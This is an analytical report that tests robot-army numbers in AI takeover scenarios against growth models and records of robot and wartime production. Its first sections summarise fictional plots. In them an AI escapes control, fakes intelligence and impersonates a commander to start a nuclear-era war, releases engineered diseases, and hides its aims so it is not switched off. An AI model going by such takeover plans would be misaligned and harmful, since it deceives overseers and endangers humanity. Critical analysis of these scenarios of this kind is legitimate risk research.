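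Some people think this is too slow. One reader expected the robot economy to be doubling in a week or less within a year or two of Laine's AIs becoming superhuman researchers. The same reader checked Laine's claim that robot factories will cover Mars by 2055. Starting from one square mile of factory, that takes about 25 doublings. The reader thought one doubling a year was realistic because Tesla's factories around 2020 took about a year to build and to produce their own weight in goods. That comparison supports a doubling time of one year, but not five months.

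By 2034 in Laine's story, the American military can field "hundreds of millions of small drones and millions of robot soldiers". At two workers per humanoid, the world's factories ship about 120 million humanoids that year, so a few million soldiers would be a small share. Laine gives no production figure for the drones.

These forces rarely fight. In 2036 an American president learns that pressing a button would remove the government of Venezuela, and presses it. A year later the United States and China fire projectiles at each other's unstaffed bases on Mars, but their AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system before any of the projectiles hit. Laine focuses more on how governments use the machines at home. A government with robot soldiers and constant AI surveillance doesn't need to fear a coup or a rebellion, and once robots do the work, it doesn't need its people's labour either.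 Some dictators starve or terrorise their populations, while people in richer countries live fairly well on a small share of the output.

### Clymer's 8,000 robots

Clymer writes that by August 2026, 15% of Californians have seen a humanoid robot, but people still outnumber robots by a million to one, which means there are about 8,000 robots in a world of 8 billion people. These figures are consistent. About 6 million Californians would have seen a robot, so if a quarter of all robots were in California, each would need to have been seen by about 3,000 people. Companies in the story are making cheap robots as fast as they can because AI has solved the software problem, but Clymer gives no production rate.

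An army of 8,000 could not defeat a medium-sized country, even if the AI, U3, controlled every one of them. So U3 spreads an engineered disease as an "equalizer", to bring humanity down to its own level of physical control. The disease would not reach submarine crews or pilots in sealed shelters, who could still bomb U3's first factories. U3 therefore starts a war before releasing the disease. It plants false intelligence until the United States and China each expect an attack, then imitates an American commander and orders a strike. Within two weeks both countries have used up most of their conventional long-range missiles. Clymer compares this to the Spanish conquistadors, who turned native peoples against each other before conquering them. His comparison is fairer than Aschenbrenner's because it includes the conquistadors' local allies.

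U3 also has local allies. In the months before the outbreak, it builds bases on every major continent, hidden under canopies and stocked with batteries, AI chips, excavators, concrete mixers, machine tools and weapons. It vaccinates members of criminal groups and cults or sends them protective suits, and after the outbreak it invites them to the bases, where they set up production lines for simple goods such as radios, cameras and vaccines. U3 monitors them everywhere with cameras and microphones, and anyone who talks of rebellion disappears by the next morning.

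The surviving armies fight back, but many of the bases they hit are decoys with a few soldiers and some empty boxes. They run out of weapons and can't find the experts to make more, while U3's supply of missiles, drones and armed robots grows every day. Clymer never says how many of these weapons U3 has. The phrase "a military machine with a million hands" is figurative, and many of the hands would be human.

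By January 2027 only 3% of humanity is alive, about 240 million people. U3 is building nuclear power plants by 2029, and by 2031 robots outnumber human labourers. Clymer does not say how many labourers there are, and the growth rate depends heavily on that:

| Human labourers in early 2031 | Doubling time needed from 8,000 robots in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| 170,000 | 12 months |
| 1 million | about 8 months |
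| 120 million (half of the survivors) | about 4 months |

The first row matches the doubling time in *AI 2027*, where the zones can draw on two intact industrial economies. U3 has to match it in the ruins of a nuclear war, starting with whatever robots survived. If it keeps only 170,000 labourers, it is hard to see how they could run power stations, mines and chip plants on several continents. If it keeps many more, the robots have to multiply much faster. In a comment on Clymer's story, one reader objected that the surviving 3% couldn't maintain the industry an AI needs and that U3 would soon stop working. The objection isn't decisive, because U3 would need far less industry than a human civilisation does and could salvage a great deal. But Clymer doesn't answer it in the story, where industry "quickly recovers".

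Clymer acknowledges the weakness of this half of the story. Just after U3 escapes human control, Clymer, then 22, interrupts the narrative to say that writing it has become difficult. Clymer had not studied biology seriously since school and was trying to write battle plans for a superintelligence. Clymer could have said that U3 was clever enough to win somehow, but found this "superintelligence of the gaps" unsatisfying. All of the fighting machines appear after this passage.

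Clymer also asks readers who think the experiments would take too long, or that governments would respond better, to remember the difference between a blogger and a superintelligence. This is a reasonable request for patience with the plot, but it doesn't support the choice of 2031, because it would defend 2028 or 2050 just as well.

Some of the 2026 dates contradict each other. The war starts in July, but the outbreak two weeks later is dated June. U3 begins developing the disease in March, takes four months and releases it four weeks after finishing, which suggests a release in August. Survivors later go over every day they lived "before September 2026". Moving the outbreak to August would fix most of this, though the August scene with the robots would still show ordinary life in California a month after a war in which missiles were fired at the state. The errors make little difference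 to the robot figures, but they suggest that the figures aren't based on a careful timetable.

### Sable's androids

Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also spreads a disease, but it wants to keep industry running. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable still depends on people to maintain its hardware, so it chooses a disease that lets it decide whom to save. Those infected develop several kinds of cancer about a month later. Sable designs a personal treatment for each patient, and humanity devotes all its AI chips to running Sable.

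Before the outbreak, Sable promotes robotics research and has a human helper put some advanced robots in a remote barn. The robots that people build afterwards matter more. A tenth of the world's population dies within six months, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. A year later the cancers return, and factories start to produce androids to replace the dead, with more androids appearing as more people die.

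SuperSummary gives no number of androids, but a rough one can be estimated from the plot. A tenth of humanity is 800 million people, of whom perhaps 350 million had jobs. At Laine's rate of two workers per robot, replacing all those workers would take 175 million androids. To build them in two years, factories would have to average about seven million a month, seven times the output in *AI 2027*, while their own staff were dying. Sable would need far fewer if it replaced only the workers it needed for power, chips and data centres.

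The androids matter only until Sable has molecular factories. Three years after its release, Sable works out how to improve itself without changing its goals and quickly becomes a superintelligence. About a week later it has the factories, which can copy themselves from common elements in the air, perhaps as often as once an hour. At that rate, one gram of machinery would become a billion tonnes in about 50 hours, compared with 50 years at one doubling a year. Waste heat then limits growth, and Sable lets the oceans boil to cool its reactors.

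Yudkowsky and Soares explain the pace in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page of the book's online supplement. They wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible" path. They could have had Sable jump from its first night of thinking straight to superintelligence, which they consider entirely plausible, but they thought it would feel less plausible to readers. That version would leave out the chapters with the barn and the androids, so the robots are in the story partly because readers find them easier to believe in than a sudden leap.

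This is an unusually direct statement that a scenario's timing was chosen to help the reader, and it makes the androids weak evidence about real factories. It doesn't count against the authors' main claim, which they say in *Why did you pick this setup?* rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the story. They also invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. A long delay before robots can replace people is one thing that could limit an AI's power, so anyone writing such a story would need a realistic estimate of that delay.

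### Inherited and improvised forces

An AI can inherit machines that states, companies or households built for their own purposes, because it already runs them. It can also improvise a force from whatever it can gather in secret, including people, as in Clymer's scenario. *AI 2027*, Aschenbrenner and Laine all describe inherited machines, though Aschenbrenner worries mainly about which state owns them. Still, he expects superintelligent systems to be running the American military and economy by the end of the transition, and sees a real possibility that people will lose control as they entrust more to them.

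In scenarios where an AI takes over robots that people have already built, the robots number in the billions, or are built by the millions each month, because rival countries race to outbuild each other. The AI needs few of them for fighting, since the strongest forces on both sides already obey it, and needs the rest as workers. Such a plot is weakest in assuming that the AI can control the robots. If the armed forces ran their robots on separate, simpler software that the AI could not reach, the AI might command none of them, even in a country with 100 million robots.

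An improvised force has to stay small to avoid being noticed, so the AI has to shrink its opponents' forces instead. Suppose U3 had 10,000 fighting machines, each worth ten soldiers. The United States and China have about 3.3 million people on active duty between them, so U3 would be outmatched by about 33 to one. If the disease killed 97% of those soldiers, about 100,000 would be left, and the two sides would be evenly matched. Without the disease, U3 would need about 330,000 machines to match them.

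But the disease reduces the work of keeping an AI running far less than it reduces the number of soldiers the AI needs. A chip plant needs about the same staff whether it has a thousand customers or one. Killing most people also makes workers much harder to find, which is why Clymer's AI depends on its recruits for years. Sable avoids the problem by weakening humanity just enough that people build the androids themselves, so it starts with an improvised force and later gains a much larger one.

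How much an error in the robot figures would matter also depends on the plot. If a scenario has ten times too many robots, correcting it delays the story by about 3.3 doubling times, which is more than three years at the rate in *AI 2027* and about 16 months at Laine's later rate. In *AI 2027* the delay would come before the AIs move against humanity, so they would have to hide their aims for three more years while people could still switch them off. In Clymer's story it would come after humanity has lost, so U3 could survive even a long delay if its recruits kept the chips running.

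A scenario of advanced AI need not include robot armies. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sets out five scenarios for policymakers, which differ mainly in how fast AI research automates itself and whether one actor or several controls the technology. The first, Plateau, gives no robot count in either ending. Even the darker ending is about hacking, ransomware and disinformation, and governments respond with cyber defences.

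The table compares all the takeover scenarios. The endgame is the part of a story in which control passes irreversibly out of human hands or, in Aschenbrenner's case, to one state.

| Scenario | Kind of machine | Number | Builder | Time taken | Role in the endgame | Grade of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Humanoids, vehicles, machine tools, drones | 1 million a month by the end of 2028 | Workers under AI direction in American and Chinese zones, later robots | About a year after superintelligence | Makes the AIs self-sufficient; drones kill survivors | Date anchored, quantity argued |
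| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same | 1 million a month, projected for mid-2028 | The same | Four or five months | Drones assist a coup in China | Argued |
| Situational Awareness | Tiny drones, interceptors, robot police | "Millions or billions" of drones; millions of interceptors and of police | Robot factories of rival states | A few years' delay for robotics, then no date | Disarms a nuclear rival; keeps a dictator in power | Numbers asserted; value of a technological lead anchored |
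| Laine | Humanoids, then many other forms | 40 million shipped in 2033; 4.5 trillion worker equivalents in 2040 | Companies, later the robots themselves | 11 years from the first household deliveries | Ends the need for human labour | Argued to 2035, then asserted |
| Laine, military | Small drones, robot soldiers | Hundreds of millions of drones and millions of soldiers by 2034 | United States | Five years from the first household deliveries | Ends the threat of revolt | Asserted |
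| Clymer | Humanoids, drones, armed robots | About 8,000 humanoids in August 2026; more robots than human labourers by 2031 | Companies, then recruits in hidden bases | Over four years after the attack | Holds off the last armies, then replaces the recruits | Asserted |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, as told by SuperSummary | Androids, then molecular factories | No count | Human industry with Sable's help, then Sable | About three years from release to superintelligence | Keeps industry running as people die | Asserted |

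## Growth models of robots building robots

The largest robot counts in the scenarios depend on robots building more robots. A converted car plant can build the first robots, but to reach billions, robots would also have to make the steel, the machine tools and the next factories. Several researchers have estimated how fast such an economy could double, and most arrive at about a year. *AI 2027* gives the same figure, but the most detailed calculations were published after it.

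### What AI 2027 relies on

For the theory, *AI 2027* refers readers to the section on the industrial explosion in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which Forethought had published a month earlier. Like Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that robots would remove the shortage of labour, but they add two calculations.

In the first model, automated factories need two years to produce their own equivalent, and three quarters of them work on making more factories. The stock grows 1.75-fold every two years, so it doubles in about two and a half years. In the second model, a $100,000 robot replaces labour that costs $50,000 a year and works about five times the hours of an employee. It costs $25,000 a year to run, so it earns back its price in under six months. The one-year figure in *AI 2027* falls between these results, but MacAskill and Moorhouse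 do not derive it. They conclude only that output could double every few years or even every few months.

*AI 2027* also compares doubling times. The world economy doubles about every twenty years, and China has at times doubled its economy in under ten. A car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. Plants and insects can double in weeks. The most extreme example in *AI 2027* is hypothetical, something like an indigestible alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Two months would be enough, since a single cell ten micrometres across would need about 82 doublings, or 41 days, to cover them.

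The car factory is the most useful of these comparisons, but it is loose. A factory consists of presses, welding arms and concrete, so producing its own weight in cars doesn't reproduce it. The comparison also leaves out the weight of the steelworks, mines and suppliers' plants that do much of the work of making a car. It therefore gives the doubling time in *AI 2027* some support, but not strong support.

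### Two routes to one year

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, May 2025) discussed the question at more length a month after the scenario appeared. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note. They make two estimates, both assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

The first estimate treats manufacturing as a machine that makes more of itself. In 2022, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value (the note misprints both figures as billions):

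$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar adjust this estimate in three ways. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens it a little. The value added also has to cover human wages, but they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh that. They also suppose that superhuman managers could get two to four times as much out of the same machines, which brings the estimate to about a year or less. This last factor, which is a judgement, shortens the estimate the most.

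Strictly speaking, 2.1 years is a payback time. If manufacturers reinvested their output as it came, the capital would grow at a continuously compounded rate of 48% a year and double in about 1.4 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.48), before allowing for wear. So 2.1 years is a somewhat pessimistic starting figure for the doubling time.

The second estimate asks how long a humanoid robot takes to earn its own price. A manual worker in the United States makes about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the usual pace would do $240,000 of work:

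$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 5 months

But the price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory, because the factory's owner pays it off over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, they would need a new set of factories every year, and each robot's share of the factory cost would be about ten times as large. New plants would also have to open within weeks to keep up with a five-month doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar think both problems become minor at a doubling time of around two years, so they raise the estimate to one to two years. They then lower it to about one year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay might make up half the cost of a robot.

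They trust the second method less. The main text of their note puts the initial doubling time "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years". The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on the shorter doubling time.

### Three stages and a speed limit

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start with human workers. AI would direct manual workers, much as it does in *AI 2027*, and reorganise their firms. They attribute a twofold gain to better individual work, a threefold gain to better-run organisations, and another twofold gain to office workers moving into manual jobs. These multiply to twelve, which they round to ten. In a forum summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, they say this tenfold rise in physical output could come "within a few years".

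In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and the doubling time is about a year. A whole set of factories copies itself, rather than any single robot, by making the parts for the machines that make the parts. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger objects. Small things generally take less time to build. One engineer, commenting on a later growth model, calculated that a machine shop shrunk to a fifth of its size in every dimension could copy itself in about five weeks, compared with about a year at full size.

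The doubling time would also shorten as makers gained experience. If robots become twice as easy to make, they can multiply twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve:

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
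| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Robots, from an investment firm that gives no raw data | 1 |

They settle on one to five doublings. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. If the pattern continued, the doubling time would reach zero after six years, so something has to stop it.

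Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for an upper limit on the speed of growth. Some bacteria populations double within hours, but bacteria are too simple to rebuild an economy. Populations of fruit flies, which have brains and limbs, can double in days, and those of rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore take days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time.

They also check whether the Earth's energy supply would limit growth first. Five per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids at 100 watts each, about a billion times the number built so far. By the time that many existed, the learning curves would cut the doubling time to a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the aggressive one. No factory can copy itself in a second, so the last result suggests that learning curves stop being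 reliable long before production has grown a billionfold.

### Binder's industry tables

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (August 2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, replaced the single ratio for manufacturing with data on 402 American industries. Binder concluded that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, even without new technology or superintelligence.

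His data come from the government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. With only one industry, the calculation would be short. If each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials, wears out *d* dollars of equipment and needs *k* dollars of equipment in place, the fastest growth rate is:

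*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) ÷ *k*

With invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, *g* is 0.67 a year and the economy doubles in ln 2 ÷ *g*, or about a year. Binder solves this balance for all industries together and finds the mix that grows fastest. That mix has far more machinery, metal and construction than the present economy, with machinery rising from 1% of output to 17%.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind the essay, he adds the obstacles one at a time. Each row below includes the ones above it, and the figures are doubling times in months:

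| What the model includes | Factories keep today's hours | Round the clock, with maintenance stops | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The price of robots makes little difference to these results. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot, which would pay for itself in about six weeks, but making robots free would shorten the doubling time by only about a month. Robots can't keep multiplying unless steelworks, power stations and machine shops multiply too, and those take much longer to pay for themselves. This is why Davidson and Hadshar's second estimate, which starts from the price of a robot, needed such large corrections. Binder overstates the point slightly in the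 essay, where he says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not matter much. In the technical series, such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18 when factories run round the clock.

Binder and Forethought agree on about a year, but they did not work independently. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for pointing them to the capital method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series. Their agreement is still some evidence, because Binder used much more detailed data and didn't need to assume that superhuman managers would make each machine more productive.

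He is less optimistic about the early years. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from today's economy, which makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow at full speed. Energy production takes about four years to double, including construction time, and then only about two years to double again. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth.

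This is hard to reconcile with a tenfold rise in output from AI-directed workers within a few years. Ten times as many goods would need about ten times as much metal and much more electricity, however well the workers perform. Binder also expects less from good management than Forethought does. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he reports that a factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more from its inputs than the average one, and that AI could close perhaps a third of such gaps. Forethought's threefold gain comes from comparing whole firms, whose advantages may include better equipment.

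Most of the changes in the third part speed up growth. Binder drops the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that exist only because people work in factories. He also allows cheap equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Nearly free labour makes some old methods attractive again. For example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers used less machinery per tonne than a 2017 mill with five. With these changes, the economy doubles every four to eight months.

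Binder uses energy to estimate the upper limit on growth. A power system can't double faster than it can produce the energy needed to build another one, which takes today's large solar farms about a year. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he designs a system of thin panels that need to last only one year, with matching batteries and power lines, and includes the factories that make them. Such a system could double every ten days to a month, which supports Davidson and Hadshar's "weeks" more than their "days". Even then, chips and complex machinery might slow the rest of the economy. Binder also rejects an economy that runs on something like algae, because algae cannot generate electricity or send energy over long distances.

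### Does AI 2027 fit its own growth rate?

*AI 2027* gives two clues to how fast its robots multiply. One is a doubling time of about a year, or somewhat less with outside trade. The other is the team's statement that growth speeds up by "about 1.5 orders of magnitude" (a factor of about 32) over a few years. Dividing the usual doubling time of twenty years by 32 gives seven to eight months, which is consistent with the first clue.

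Starting from a million robots a month at the end of 2028, they lead to these totals:

| Doubling time | Built by the end of 2029 | Built by mid-2030 | Monthly output in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17 million | 32 million | 2.8 million |
| 7.6 months | 22 million | 46 million | 5.2 million |

Robots built during 2028, while output was still climbing, might add another five million.

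In the scenario, the robot economy fills "large parts of the ocean" by early 2030. If that means a tenth of the ocean, the area is 36 million square kilometres, and about 20 million robots would provide roughly one for every two square kilometres, even if all of them went to sea. To reach ten robots per square kilometre by early March 2030, robot output would have to double every two months from the end of 2028.

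There is a similar mismatch with energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans carries a hundred times the energy people now use. Solar panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight they receive would need to cover about a tenth of the oceans to supply that much. A robot economy that built them would have raised the world's energy supply about a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven doublings, or more than four years at 7.6 months per doubling.

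Faster learning doesn't raise the total enough. Even if the doubling time starts at 7.6 months and halves after every doubling of output, the best case in Davidson and Hadshar's range, the total is only about 40 million by early March 2030. The formula then gives an infinite total in April, a sign that it no longer describes anything real.

A modest number of robots could build mostly unstaffed structures in the ocean, but 20 million would probably be too few to fill much of it in a year or two, even if each did the work of four people. The scenario's stated growth rate fits its account of crowded zones in 2029 much better than its account of 2030. The 2030 account would require the robots to double every month or two, which the team discusses as an eventual possibility but does not adopt as the growth rate.

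Even the lower totals are ambitious compared with Binder's model. With a doubling time of one year, *AI 2027* passes 20 million robots in early 2030, about two years after superintelligence. Binder's model takes about four years from full automation to reach that number. The scenario has superintelligent designers and two countries' factories, so taking half as long is not absurd.

### Objections and replies

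One of several criticisms of these models is that they use dollar values as a proxy for machines. The $2.6 trillion of value that American manufacturers add includes medicines and breakfast cereal, which can't be used to build factories. Binder's tables separate the industries, so his model doesn't treat cereal as an input for making lathes. But the tables still combine many different products within each industry, and he warns against taking the dollar shares too literally.

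The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* questions the economic theory behind such projections. In the standard formula, output is *Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α), where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is technology. When α is below 1, adding capital to a fixed workforce brings smaller and smaller gains. Earlier projections of explosive growth by Davidson and others set α to 1, so output always grows in proportion to capital. The usual defence is that robots are both capital and labour, so a second town with the same number of factories and robots should produce as much as the first. This is reasonable as long as the second town can also get its own ore, land and specialised parts.

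Specialised parts may be the main constraint on growth. Denain and Rivière find that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes used in robot joints, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. In the comments on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, a forum version of the first part of Binder's series, one reader argued that advanced chips would probably be the main bottleneck because the industry is so complex and has such long lead times. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could build extra chip plants to make up for slow ones. He also said that he had not studied the question in detail and that the problem might be hidden within a larger sector in his tables. The reader was not persuaded, since more money may not speed up such an industry. This is the least settled of these disputes, and it matters because the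 AI itself runs on chips.

Raw materials look less likely to stop the first few doublings. Mining is about 1% of output, and Binder expects the equipment needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc to rise two- or threefold over those doublings, which barely changes his result. Oil is harder to replace. A fourfold expansion would use up most of what remains, and an economy that switched to solar or nuclear power would double every 17 to 18 months instead of every 11. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that raising energy use a hundredfold with ordinary solar plants would take 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times all known and suspected deposits, but they expect miners to turn to poorer ore and engineers to find substitutes.

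Factories also take time to build, and this matters more the faster the economy grows. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, describes a sceptical view in which build times and regulation stretch the whole process over decades. Binder's third part has a simple way to measure the effect of build times. If an economy would grow at rate *r* with no delay, a delay of τ years lowers the rate to the *g* that satisfies *g* = *r* × e^(−*g*τ). With a delay of six months, the results are:

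| Growth rate without delay | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 8.3 months | 11.8 months |
| 2 a year | 4.2 months | 7.3 months |
| 10 a year | 0.8 months | 3.1 months |

Making the machines ten times as productive speeds up growth less than fourfold. Build times are therefore little obstacle to a doubling time of one year, but they are a serious obstacle to a doubling time of weeks unless robots can also build factories in weeks.

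Another reader of Binder's series asked who would buy all these goods, since people don't need a new car every other day. Others answered that an AI building factories for its own ends doesn't need customers, and that governments in an arms race can always use more. Both answers fit takeover scenarios better than an ordinary economy. If people stayed in charge and were content with, say, three times as much as they have now, growth might stop early.

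Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, writes that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because the tables show how fast the machines could multiply if someone chose to reinvest nearly everything, but not whether anyone would.

### Before automation and during a war

All these estimates of a yearly doubling assume robots that can already do almost any physical job, so they can't date the start of the explosion. In the first part of his series, Binder acknowledges that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen. He has a good reply to people who think a few jobs will always need humans. If one task in twenty needs them, workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, and output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. But the *AI 2027* dates depend on the early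 stage of automation, and his reply is about the last stage. In the scenario, people build the first robots, and no growth model covers the months in which robot output rises from almost nothing to a million a month.

The size of the robot population is also a poor guide to whether the AI is self-sufficient. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) separates direct growth, in which ordinary factories build androids, from replicative growth, in which androids build more androids. Factories run by people could in principle make more androids than there are humans, and a small minority of androids could run a complete production chain alone. Starting from 100,000 androids and 8 billion people, androids would need about 16 doublings to outnumber people, or about 16 years at one doubling a year. An AI that needs only enough machines to run its mines, power stations and chip plants could be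 self-sufficient much sooner.

The models also have no variable for war. Binder writes in his essay that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, and that such an economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead. A lead in technology doesn't follow from Binder's model, where the economy grows by copying the methods of 2017. Twice the output would mean twice as many of the same weapons, and a rival with nuclear missiles could still launch them.

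The models also leave out enemy attacks on the factories. If robots and factories double every year but an enemy destroys half of them every year, their number doesn't grow.

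## Production records and wartime precedents

Production records are better evidence than growth models for the first few million robots, because people have to build those in ordinary factories. Denain and Rivière gathered a large set of these records for the research group Epoch AI in April 2026. They ask how fast manufacturers could respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, making demand for them almost unlimited.

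The estimates are based on how fast robot output is growing, how fast the output of other goods grew in past emergencies, and which of the things a robot factory needs would run short. They leave out robots that build more robots, on the assumption that these would matter only after the first few waves of production. They also assume that ordinary people, rather than superintelligent managers, run everything. *AI 2027* relies on such managers from the start, so the estimates show roughly what its factories could do without them.

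### What factories make now

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is the least reliable of these trends. Going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. Four-legged robots are a better guide because customers already use them for inspection and security, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600.

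Denain and Rivière calculate that if the trends continued, the world would make about 75 million humanoids and 312 million drones in 2031. They call the humanoid figure speculative. The drone figure doesn't match their doubling time, since 16 million drones doubling every 33 months would become only about 73 million by then.

Humanoid robot output has stayed fairly close to its trend in 2026. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The third quarter alone matched all of 2025, so output has been doubling about every seven months.

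Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ a good deal. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 by one firm, more than 22,000 by Counterpoint, and more than 30,000 by a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Another Chinese industry group puts China's shipments above 40,000, but *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) notes that the group didn't disclose its method. The highest count is about twice the lowest, and at the industry's growth rate, shipments would grow by that much in about seven months. A single company's total also depends on what is counted. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215.

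Few of these robots do the work an AI would need. By Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, 19% to guiding visitors or shoppers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). Manufacturing and logistics together account for about 4,000 robots.

Forecasts have changed quickly too. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000 humanoids (Liao, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, 2026). The market research firm IDC expects more than 750,000 a year worldwide by 2030 (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). That would require output to double only about once a year, so IDC evidently expects growth to slow.

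### Growth in wartime

To estimate what a sudden rise in demand could do, Denain and Rivière compare the yearly growth in output of several goods before and after a shock:

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
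| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1-fold | 4.65-fold | about 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

First-person-view drones are small drones that pilots steer through an onboard camera. Their makers started in workshops and now build more than two million a year. The American synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with huge government spending. Shells are much simpler than robots, but their output still grew only 1.7-fold a year, which suggests that urgent demand alone does not guarantee rapid growth.

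Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the likely range for robots, leaving out the highest and lowest ratios in the table. They suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when humanoid output is about 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that growth rate by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold growth a year, so after three years the world would make roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

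The top of this range requires faster growth than any case in the table, because the calculation applies a wartime ratio to an industry that is already growing very fast. Only the American tank case supports that step. Leaving out rubber matters less than it might seem, because humanoid production growing at rubber's rate would reach 20 million a year, in the middle of the range.

Wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, which companies selling robots can't do. But a robot that replaces manual workers might be worth far more to its buyers than anything in the table. Denain and Rivière say they don't know whether these cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots.

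### From decision to volume output

Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new robot factory in China takes 6 to 9 months if cost is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, so converting an old one is attractive there. Ford converted its three-million-square-foot Louisville plant from petrol to electric cars in 8 to 10 months.

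The factor of five in *AI 2027* implies a conversion time of about seven months. Ford's human managers came close to that in Louisville, which suggests that the figure is less extreme than it sounds. But Ford already knew how to build cars and had suppliers for most of the parts.

A closer comparison is Tesla's conversion of part of its plant in Fremont, California, to build the Optimus humanoid. In early 2026 Elon Musk announced that Tesla would phase out the Model S and Model X there and convert their lines to robot production (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). At the end of the second quarter, Tesla still listed the new line as under construction. In October, about nine months after the announcement, it reported the first production-quality robots.

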